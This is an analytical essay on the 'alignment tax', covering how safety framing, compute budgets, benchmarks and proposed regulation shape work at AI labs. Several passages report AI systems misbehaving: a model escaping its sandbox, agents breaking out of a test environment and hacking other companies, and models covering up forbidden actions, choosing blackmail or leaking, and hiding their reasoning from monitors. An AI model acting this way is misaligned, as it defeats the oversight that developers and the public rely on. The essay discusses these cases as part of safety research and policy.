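Another statement could address framing directly: "My manager usually talks about safety tests as delays." If two teams had similar deadlines and bonuses, but members of one agreed with this statement far more often and also skipped more tests, it would be more plausible that the manager's wording had an effect. The manager might also talk that way because the team had already fallen behind, so the lab could check whether the talk or the delays came first.

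## Does talk of an alignment tax change what researchers work on?

Talk of an alignment tax has probably encouraged research on reducing the tax, as the people who spread the term wanted. There is much less evidence that it drives people or money away from safety work. In the best-documented dispute over resources, OpenAI's safety team didn't get the computing power the company had promised, even though OpenAI had publicly described safety as one of its most important tasks.

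Researchers choose projects months or years ahead, partly by guessing what managers will fund and what colleagues will respect. Someone who keeps hearing that safety slows capability might join a team that doesn't work on safety. A person already working on safety might avoid a good project because it would also make AI more powerful. Either effect could matter a great deal even if the lab tests its next model as carefully as before.

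### Research on shrinking the tax

After Huang and colleagues published *Safety Tax* in 2025, several groups proposed methods for reducing the capability loss, and one used the term in its paper's title. A name and a simple measurement make a problem easy to start working on, because anyone with a few chips can train a model, test it twice and try to narrow the gap.

These papers, though, mostly measure only the points a model loses on reasoning tests after it learns to refuse. Delay probably hurts the leading labs more, but there is no standard test for it, so the term may be drawing effort towards the part of the tax that is easiest to measure. Some of this work would also have happened without the term, since researchers were studying forgetting in neural networks long before anyone called it a safety tax.

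### A survey of alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, the company that argues for pursuing a negative alignment tax, surveyed alignment researchers on how they saw the relationship between safety and capability. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio recruited people through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and offered to donate $40 for each eligible person who completed the survey. Only researchers who were working on alignment with grant funding at the time were eligible. About 125 people took part.

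Respondents rated a series of statements on a five-point scale. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals". The remaining 30% and 35% include people who chose the middle of the scale, so the shares who agreed were smaller.

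Most of these researchers therefore reject the idea that a project must serve one goal or the other, but they may still believe in the alignment tax. Someone who thinks that aligning a model lowers its performance by 5% could easily disagree with both statements, because a lab can accept that loss and still do both kinds of research.

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict what the alignment community as a whole believed, and they expected considerably more hostility to capability work than the survey found. This misperception could matter more than the percentages. Suppose a researcher thinks of a training method that would make a model both more honest and better at coding. She sees nothing wrong with it but works on something else because she expects colleagues to disapprove. If enough people did this, a belief that few of them held could still change what the field works on. The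 published results don't show whether anyone had dropped a project for this reason.

AE Studio's explanation is that alignment researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for their work to add much. This is a guess from a company with an interest in work that serves both goals. The respondents don't seem relaxed about AI progress in general, since more than 60% supported pausing it or slowing it dramatically.

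The survey is a poor guide to opinion inside AI labs. The sample included at least one researcher each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also researchers from universities, training programmes and small non-profits. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. AE Studio didn't set out to survey product engineers, who seem more likely to see safety as a nuisance.

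Some respondents may not even have been grant-funded. The donations AE Studio lists for this survey correspond to 93 people, so about a quarter of the sample either weren't eligible or didn't choose a charity. AE Studio kept the full sample for most of its analysis and found that stricter criteria made no significant difference to its main results.

The answers also suggest that the prospect of quick results influences what people work on. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and least enthusiastic about theory. AE Studio suspects that people favour the first two because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. It works on less popular approaches itself, which may incline it towards this explanation, but it would not be unusual for young researchers seeking their next grant to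 prefer quick results.

### The rule against making AI more capable

Some safety researchers think they should avoid work that also advances AI in general. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the best-known case for this in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts. They called such advances "capabilities externalities" and argued that safety research should minimize them, because more capable AI could bring dangerous systems sooner.

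Hendrycks and Woodside start from the fact that many measures of safety improve whenever models get better. Image classifiers that do well on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, also tend to be good at noticing pictures unlike anything in their training. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier, which other people are doing anyway. But their trend line suggests that even a classifier with a perfect ImageNet score, given one strange picture and one ordinary one, would rate the strange one as more unusual only about 88% of the time. To do much better, researchers would have to work specifically on noticing strange pictures.

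Hendrycks and Woodside therefore want researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, and to prefer methods that improve only safety. They think many such methods exist, including defences against inputs designed to fool a model. They don't favour making models less capable, since developers would be less likely to use them, and they accept that some gain in capability might one day be justified.

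A simple rule also guards against wishful thinking, because people at a lab in a race can easily convince themselves that a popular and profitable project will help safety in the end. Defenders of the rule cite InstructGPT. They think an alignment team's work on it brought ChatGPT forward by months or years, which made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the race.

The rule against alignment work that makes models more capable doesn't really follow from the idea of an alignment tax. If alignment work always made models less capable, nobody would need the rule. Hendrycks and Woodside worry about the alignment bonus. So when a safety researcher turns down a project because it would improve capability, fear of speeding up AI explains the choice better than belief in the tax.

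Supporters of work that advances both safety and capability reply that its side effects on capability are small compared with the safety progress researchers would give up to avoid them. One critic of a rule against such side effects would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capability progress than one unit of safety progress alone. The critic also estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up AI as a whole by less than 1%. If dangerous AI were ten years away, a 1% speed-up would bring it about five weeks closer.

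Critics also point out that many safety problems are commercial problems too. A company can't use a model for much if it confidently states falsehoods, so fixing that makes AI more valuable. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because defenders of the rule are mainly concerned with general abilities such as reasoning and planning, and they accept that safety itself has some commercial value.

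The 1% estimate is a rough guess about an average, which may be misleading. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that a small share of research has most of the impact. If that is true of safety work, one project could speed up AI more than hundreds of others combined. RLHF is the obvious candidate, since alignment researchers did much of the early work on it and every leading lab now uses it. But critics of the rule blame the rush after ChatGPT on OpenAI's decision to release it free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention.

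It is unclear how many researchers follow the rule. The statement in AE Studio's survey would forbid any alignment research with *some* chance of advancing capabilities, which goes further than Hendrycks and Woodside do. A researcher could reject that statement and still turn down a project that would mainly make a model more capable.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company's budget can change what researchers work on more directly than any narrative. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

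*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Jan Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned. A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of their article.

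OpenAI may not have technically broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI also said in its announcement that it expected other teams to contribute to the work, so some of the computing power might have gone to them. And the promise covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it should have become easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

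Judging by OpenAI's public statements, cost framing doesn't explain the shortfall well. The company had said that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence and that nobody knew how to control it, which is about as strong a case for safety spending as a company could make. Competition for chips is a more natural explanation. Any chip the superalignment team used was unavailable to product teams, which could probably show results sooner.

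Office politics also seems to have contributed to the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its budget. Another source disputed this, saying the problem had existed from the start.

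Nobody has published what executives told one another when they refused the requests. If they discussed each request only in terms of what other projects would lose, cost framing may have made refusal easier. OpenAI could use its own records to compare how often it refused different teams. Refusing nearly everyone would suggest that chips were scarce, while refusing the superalignment team more often than teams with equally good proposals would show that it gave safety a lower priority. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the way executives talked affected their decisions.

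The episode may also have affected careers, since a young researcher who saw OpenAI refuse a safety team's requests and then disband the team could reasonably decide that capability work was a safer career. Kahn reported that at least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months. But researchers who chose capability work for this reason would be responding to what happened to the team, and might do so even if they had never heard of an alignment tax.

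After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". This joint framing came just as the company was breaking up its best-known safety team. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm so that they wouldn't be isolated. Working alongside everyone else could make safety seem less like an outside claim on other people's computing power, but it also makes it harder to tell how much safety gets.

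In August 2026 OpenAI announced that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That 20% isn't comparable with the earlier promise, which was for long-term research. Still, OpenAI called safety vital in 2023 but apparently gave the team little of what it had promised, and in 2026 it described safety as a large cost and accepted it. Urgency probably explains the difference better than language does, because by then one of OpenAI's unreleased models had escaped from its sandbox.

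### Why two interpretability teams changed direction

Urgency also seems to have changed what researchers do at Anthropic. For years the company's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks produce their behaviour. In December 2026 Lindsey said that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

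The stated reasons concern what recent models do. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works less well if the model can solve a problem without writing much. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing much, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

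Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models in favour of problems it could help solve directly. The team now chooses problems that suit its members' particular strengths and checks its progress with experiments. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, named Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect when it was being tested as one influence. The two teams follow each other's work, so their changes aren't independent cases.

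These explanations are about which problems are pressing and which methods work, and they don't obviously involve safety reducing capability. Commercial needs could still have influenced the choices. A monitor ready next year might help Anthropic release its next model, whereas a full theory of neural networks might take too long to help with any planned product. Published accounts of a team's priorities also seldom discuss budgets or promotions.

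To learn whether talk of an alignment tax affects what its researchers work on, a lab could ask them about the last project they considered and rejected. It should ask for their reasons before mentioning the alignment tax, since hearing the phrase may make them more likely to cite it.

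## Is it better to tell staff that safety pays?

Managers can truthfully say that some safety work pays, since training a model to follow its users' intentions usually makes it more useful. But profit is a poor main reason for caring about safety. People who run tests because tests make money have no reason to run one that will lose money, and some of the most valuable tests mainly protect people outside the company. The few relevant experiments modestly support appealing to a company's values instead, though none took place in an AI lab.

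### Three ways to ask for two weeks

Before a Friday launch, a manager could tell the team what an extra safety test will cost, that the test will make money in the long run, or that they owe it to users.

The case for naming the cost is that engineers already know about it and will trust a manager less for denying it. A company that openly gives something up also shows its staff what it values. Anthropic's chief executive makes this kind of argument in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026).

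The business case can persuade people who don't care much about safety. It is narrower than joint framing, which treats a test as part of the job whether or not it earns anything. Amodei makes the business case in what he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, safety helps a lab hire, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

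An obligation still applies when safety stops being profitable. A team that believes it mustn't release a model that may hide its mistakes can agree to a test without a revenue forecast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". But staff can't work out from a sense of duty alone how much testing is enough. A manager who appeals to duty and then launches anyway may also do more harm than one who never mentioned it.

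Amodei used all three arguments within three months, so staff at a real lab probably hear a mixture.

### What experiments on framing found

Treating safety as a matter of money may change what kind of decision people think they are making. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, ran three studies of dilemmas in which people could cooperate or put themselves first. In the first two, people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. The second study suggests that this happens because a penalty can make an ethical decision look like a business one. A small penalty may lead people to ask whether breaking an agreement is worth the penalty, when they would otherwise ask whether it is acceptable.

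Suppose a lab deducts $500 from an engineer's bonus for each skipped test and pays the engineer $20,000 for launching on time. The deduction is meant to discourage skipping, but it could make skipping look like something the engineer is allowed to buy.

This research is only indirect evidence about a manager's choice of words, because Tenbrunsel and Messick varied penalties, and telling staff that safety pays doesn't penalize anyone. Penalties don't always backfire either. In research on conservation, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate when a formal penalty existed. Still, words might backfire in a similar way if they help people decide what sort of situation they are in. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, suggest that people facing these dilemmas ask, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" An engineer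 who has mostly heard about revenue may answer as a businessperson would.

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found that moral language had more influence on managers than a business case when employees wanted their company to take up a social issue, such as protecting the environment or curbing poverty. Employees tend to think that they should make a business case. The research combined several surveys with an experiment, according to the University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*, and measured success by whether the employee got the manager to do things such as spend time on the issue. Retrofit Magazine puts the sample at more than 400 US employees.

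Moral language worked best when it matched the company's own values and mission. Mayer and colleagues think this is because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. Slides on an earlier version of the research, posted by Ethical Systems (2016), describe five studies in which the business case had no effect and the moral case sometimes helped. The slides' graph of effectiveness runs only from 5 to 6, so the differences it shows are at most one point.

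These results apply more to the researcher in the Friday example than to the manager, because Mayer and colleagues studied people trying to persuade those above them. The researcher could point out that the company has promised honest models, which follows Rice Business's advice to echo the values a company already professes. But a poverty programme rarely delays a company's main product, and managers may be much harder to persuade when the request means giving up a launch. The surveys are also limited as evidence because employees might use moral language mostly with managers who already seem sympathetic.

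Managers could also state the conflict openly and ask people to meet both demands. The psychologist Ella Miron-Spektor and colleagues call this a paradoxical frame, and in *Paradoxical frames and creative sparks* (2011) they reported laboratory experiments in which such frames made people more creative. Of the experiments discussed here, these come closest to joint framing. A team told to find out whether the model hides its mistakes *and* to keep the launch date might think of releasing it to a few users first. However, solving a laboratory puzzle doesn't require anyone to give up a bonus, and a creative team might also find clever reasons to shorten the test.

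None of this research compared staff who heard that safety pays with staff who heard that it costs money but matters anyway. The trial with factory supervisors didn't either, because it changed how much supervisors talked about safety but let them choose which reasons to give.

### A test that loses money

The main objection to the business case is that it gives people no reason to act when safety doesn't pay. Suppose the two-week delay would cost the lab $20 million, and there is a 5% chance that the model conceals serious mistakes. If it does, the test has an 80% chance of revealing this. Releasing such a model would cause $1 billion of damage. The lab would bear $100 million of that through refunds and lost customers, and people outside the company would bear the other $900 million.

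The test therefore has a 4% chance of preventing the damage (5% × 80%). On average it saves $40 million, but only $4 million of that goes to the lab.

| | Cost of the delay | Average damage avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | $20 million | $4 million | −$16 million |
| Everyone else | $0 | $36 million | +$36 million |
| Total | $20 million | $40 million | +$20 million |

A manager who runs tests only when they pay should cancel this one, although the world as a whole would be $20 million better off with it. (The table leaves out what rivals gain from the delay, which would make the test look better still.)

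The result depends on the assumed 5% chance of a fault, which nobody at the lab could know with any confidence. The test is worth its total cost if the chance is at least 2.5%, but it pays for the lab only if the chance is at least 25%. Between those figures, a lab that relied on the business case would wrongly skip the test. Above 25%, the business case leads to the right decision, which may be why it sounds convincing to people who are thinking of obvious faults.

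Supporters of the business case could fairly reply that the lab's share of the damage is set too low, because a scandal might bring lawsuits and scare off customers for years. But the lab would have to bear half the total damage before the test paid for itself. The share is also likely to fall as the possible damage grows, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is more than many companies could pay.

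Cost framing does better here than its critics might expect, as long as the manager counts everyone's costs. The delay alone costs $20 million, but counting all the damage avoided, inside and outside the company, gives a net gain of $20 million.

An obligation is also a reason to run the test, but it needs a limit. If the chance of a fault were 1%, the test would cost $20 million and prevent only $8 million of damage on average. A lab that felt obliged to run every such test would rarely release anything. If the lab decided in advance which results require another test, staff would have a duty they could carry out.

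### Safetywashing

A lab that wants safety to pay can also count profitable work as safety. This safetywashing is easier when a safety test mostly measures a model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety tests do this.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including maths, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so they treated it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

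The table shows some of the results. On every test, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Test | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | .79 |
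| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | .33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −.88 |

The capability score captured 71% of the variation in the 12 ability tests, so a typical one should have a correlation of about .84 (the square root of .71) with that score. TruthfulQA therefore tracked general ability about as closely as an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measured capability.

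How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Calibration means knowing how likely you are to be right. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and gets 90% right. On the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the first model gets 0.24 and the second 0.09, only because the second knows more. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues studied, Brier scores had a correlation of .96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of .20.

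A lab could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and tell staff that safety and profit go together, even though the model might also have become more sycophantic and more useful to someone making a weapon. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies report results like these to look responsible, and that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants. People also tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety.

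The tests with high correlations may still measure something worthwhile. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users even if the improvement came from making it larger. Comparing different models also can't show what one training method added, whereas OpenAI's comparison of two models from the same starting point could. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but say people tend to drop such norms once a test becomes popular.

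*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) concludes that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, which goes well beyond its evidence. The correlations show that intuition is a poor guide to what a test measures, but they don't show that the theory has picked the wrong dangers. A reader called nostalgebraist had a smaller complaint, that the paper uses the term "slope" to explain its method but doesn't define it in the methods section.

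Newer work supports the general warning but suggests that individual correlations are less reliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, models decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Models' main scores on R-Judge correlated at .76 with their general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised correlated at only .16. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would get a better main score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

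Wang and colleagues also saw how easily a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks had a correlation of −.64, but across 18 models the correlation was .02. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample, but its models are old and much weaker than today's.

Some safety problems seem to get worse with capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several tests that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a simple reason why a better model can be less safe: GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. Staff who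 have learned that safety comes with progress would be badly prepared for these problems.

### Asking for rules that bind competitors

Some people inside the labs openly accept that safety slows capability progress and want their rivals to slow down too. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives.

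The statement didn't call for an immediate slowdown, so signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes a message in which OpenAI endorsed the effort but likewise spoke of needing to slow down "at some point in the future". Even so, nearly a quarter of the early signers didn't give their names. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named signatures and 267 anonymous ones. Some employees apparently saw a risk in publicly asking for caution, even in a statement that executives had signed.

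Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to labs that don't.

A rule that binds every lab could make the money-losing test profitable. Suppose $17 million of the test's $20 million cost comes from customers who switch to a rival during the delay, and the other $3 million from revenue that arrives late. If every lab has to run the same test and wait the same two weeks, customers have little reason to switch. The lab then loses $3 million and avoids $4 million of damage on average, so the test pays for itself.

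*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest labs backed a slower pace in September, even at a cost. Amodei's essay of 30 November went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the labs. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

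Anthropic's own step was smaller. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If a lab produced four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this work for 56 days a year, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 360, so the lab would nearly always have to use an older model. The 90-day wait would be a real sacrifice, because the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with AI's help.

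The pre-training delay that Anthropic had already acknowledged will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of the company's priorities than a pause after a model has misbehaved. The delay also benefited the company, since staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

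Critics of Amodei who want more caution think this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. This is the objection to the business case, applied to a whole company. Amodei's proposal partly supports this objection, because a lab that always profited from safety wouldn't need a law to protect it from less careful rivals.

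### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan an obvious case. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

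Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Slowing everyone down could also help whoever is ahead. In September 2026, Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

The argument is weaker against the waiting period. A lab gives up most by waiting when its new model is much better than its existing ones, so the rule would most burden the companies making the fastest progress and barely affect a start-up that only adapts other companies' models. A rule can also benefit the company that proposed it and still prevent harm to other people, as the two-week test would if every lab had to run it.

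Limiting the law to the largest developers would answer much of Sacks's objection. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. Congress has not passed any of this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although OpenAI's leaders made their own call for shared limits the same day. Until there is a law, a manager who wants to postpone a Friday launch by two weeks still has to justify a delay that competitors may not face.
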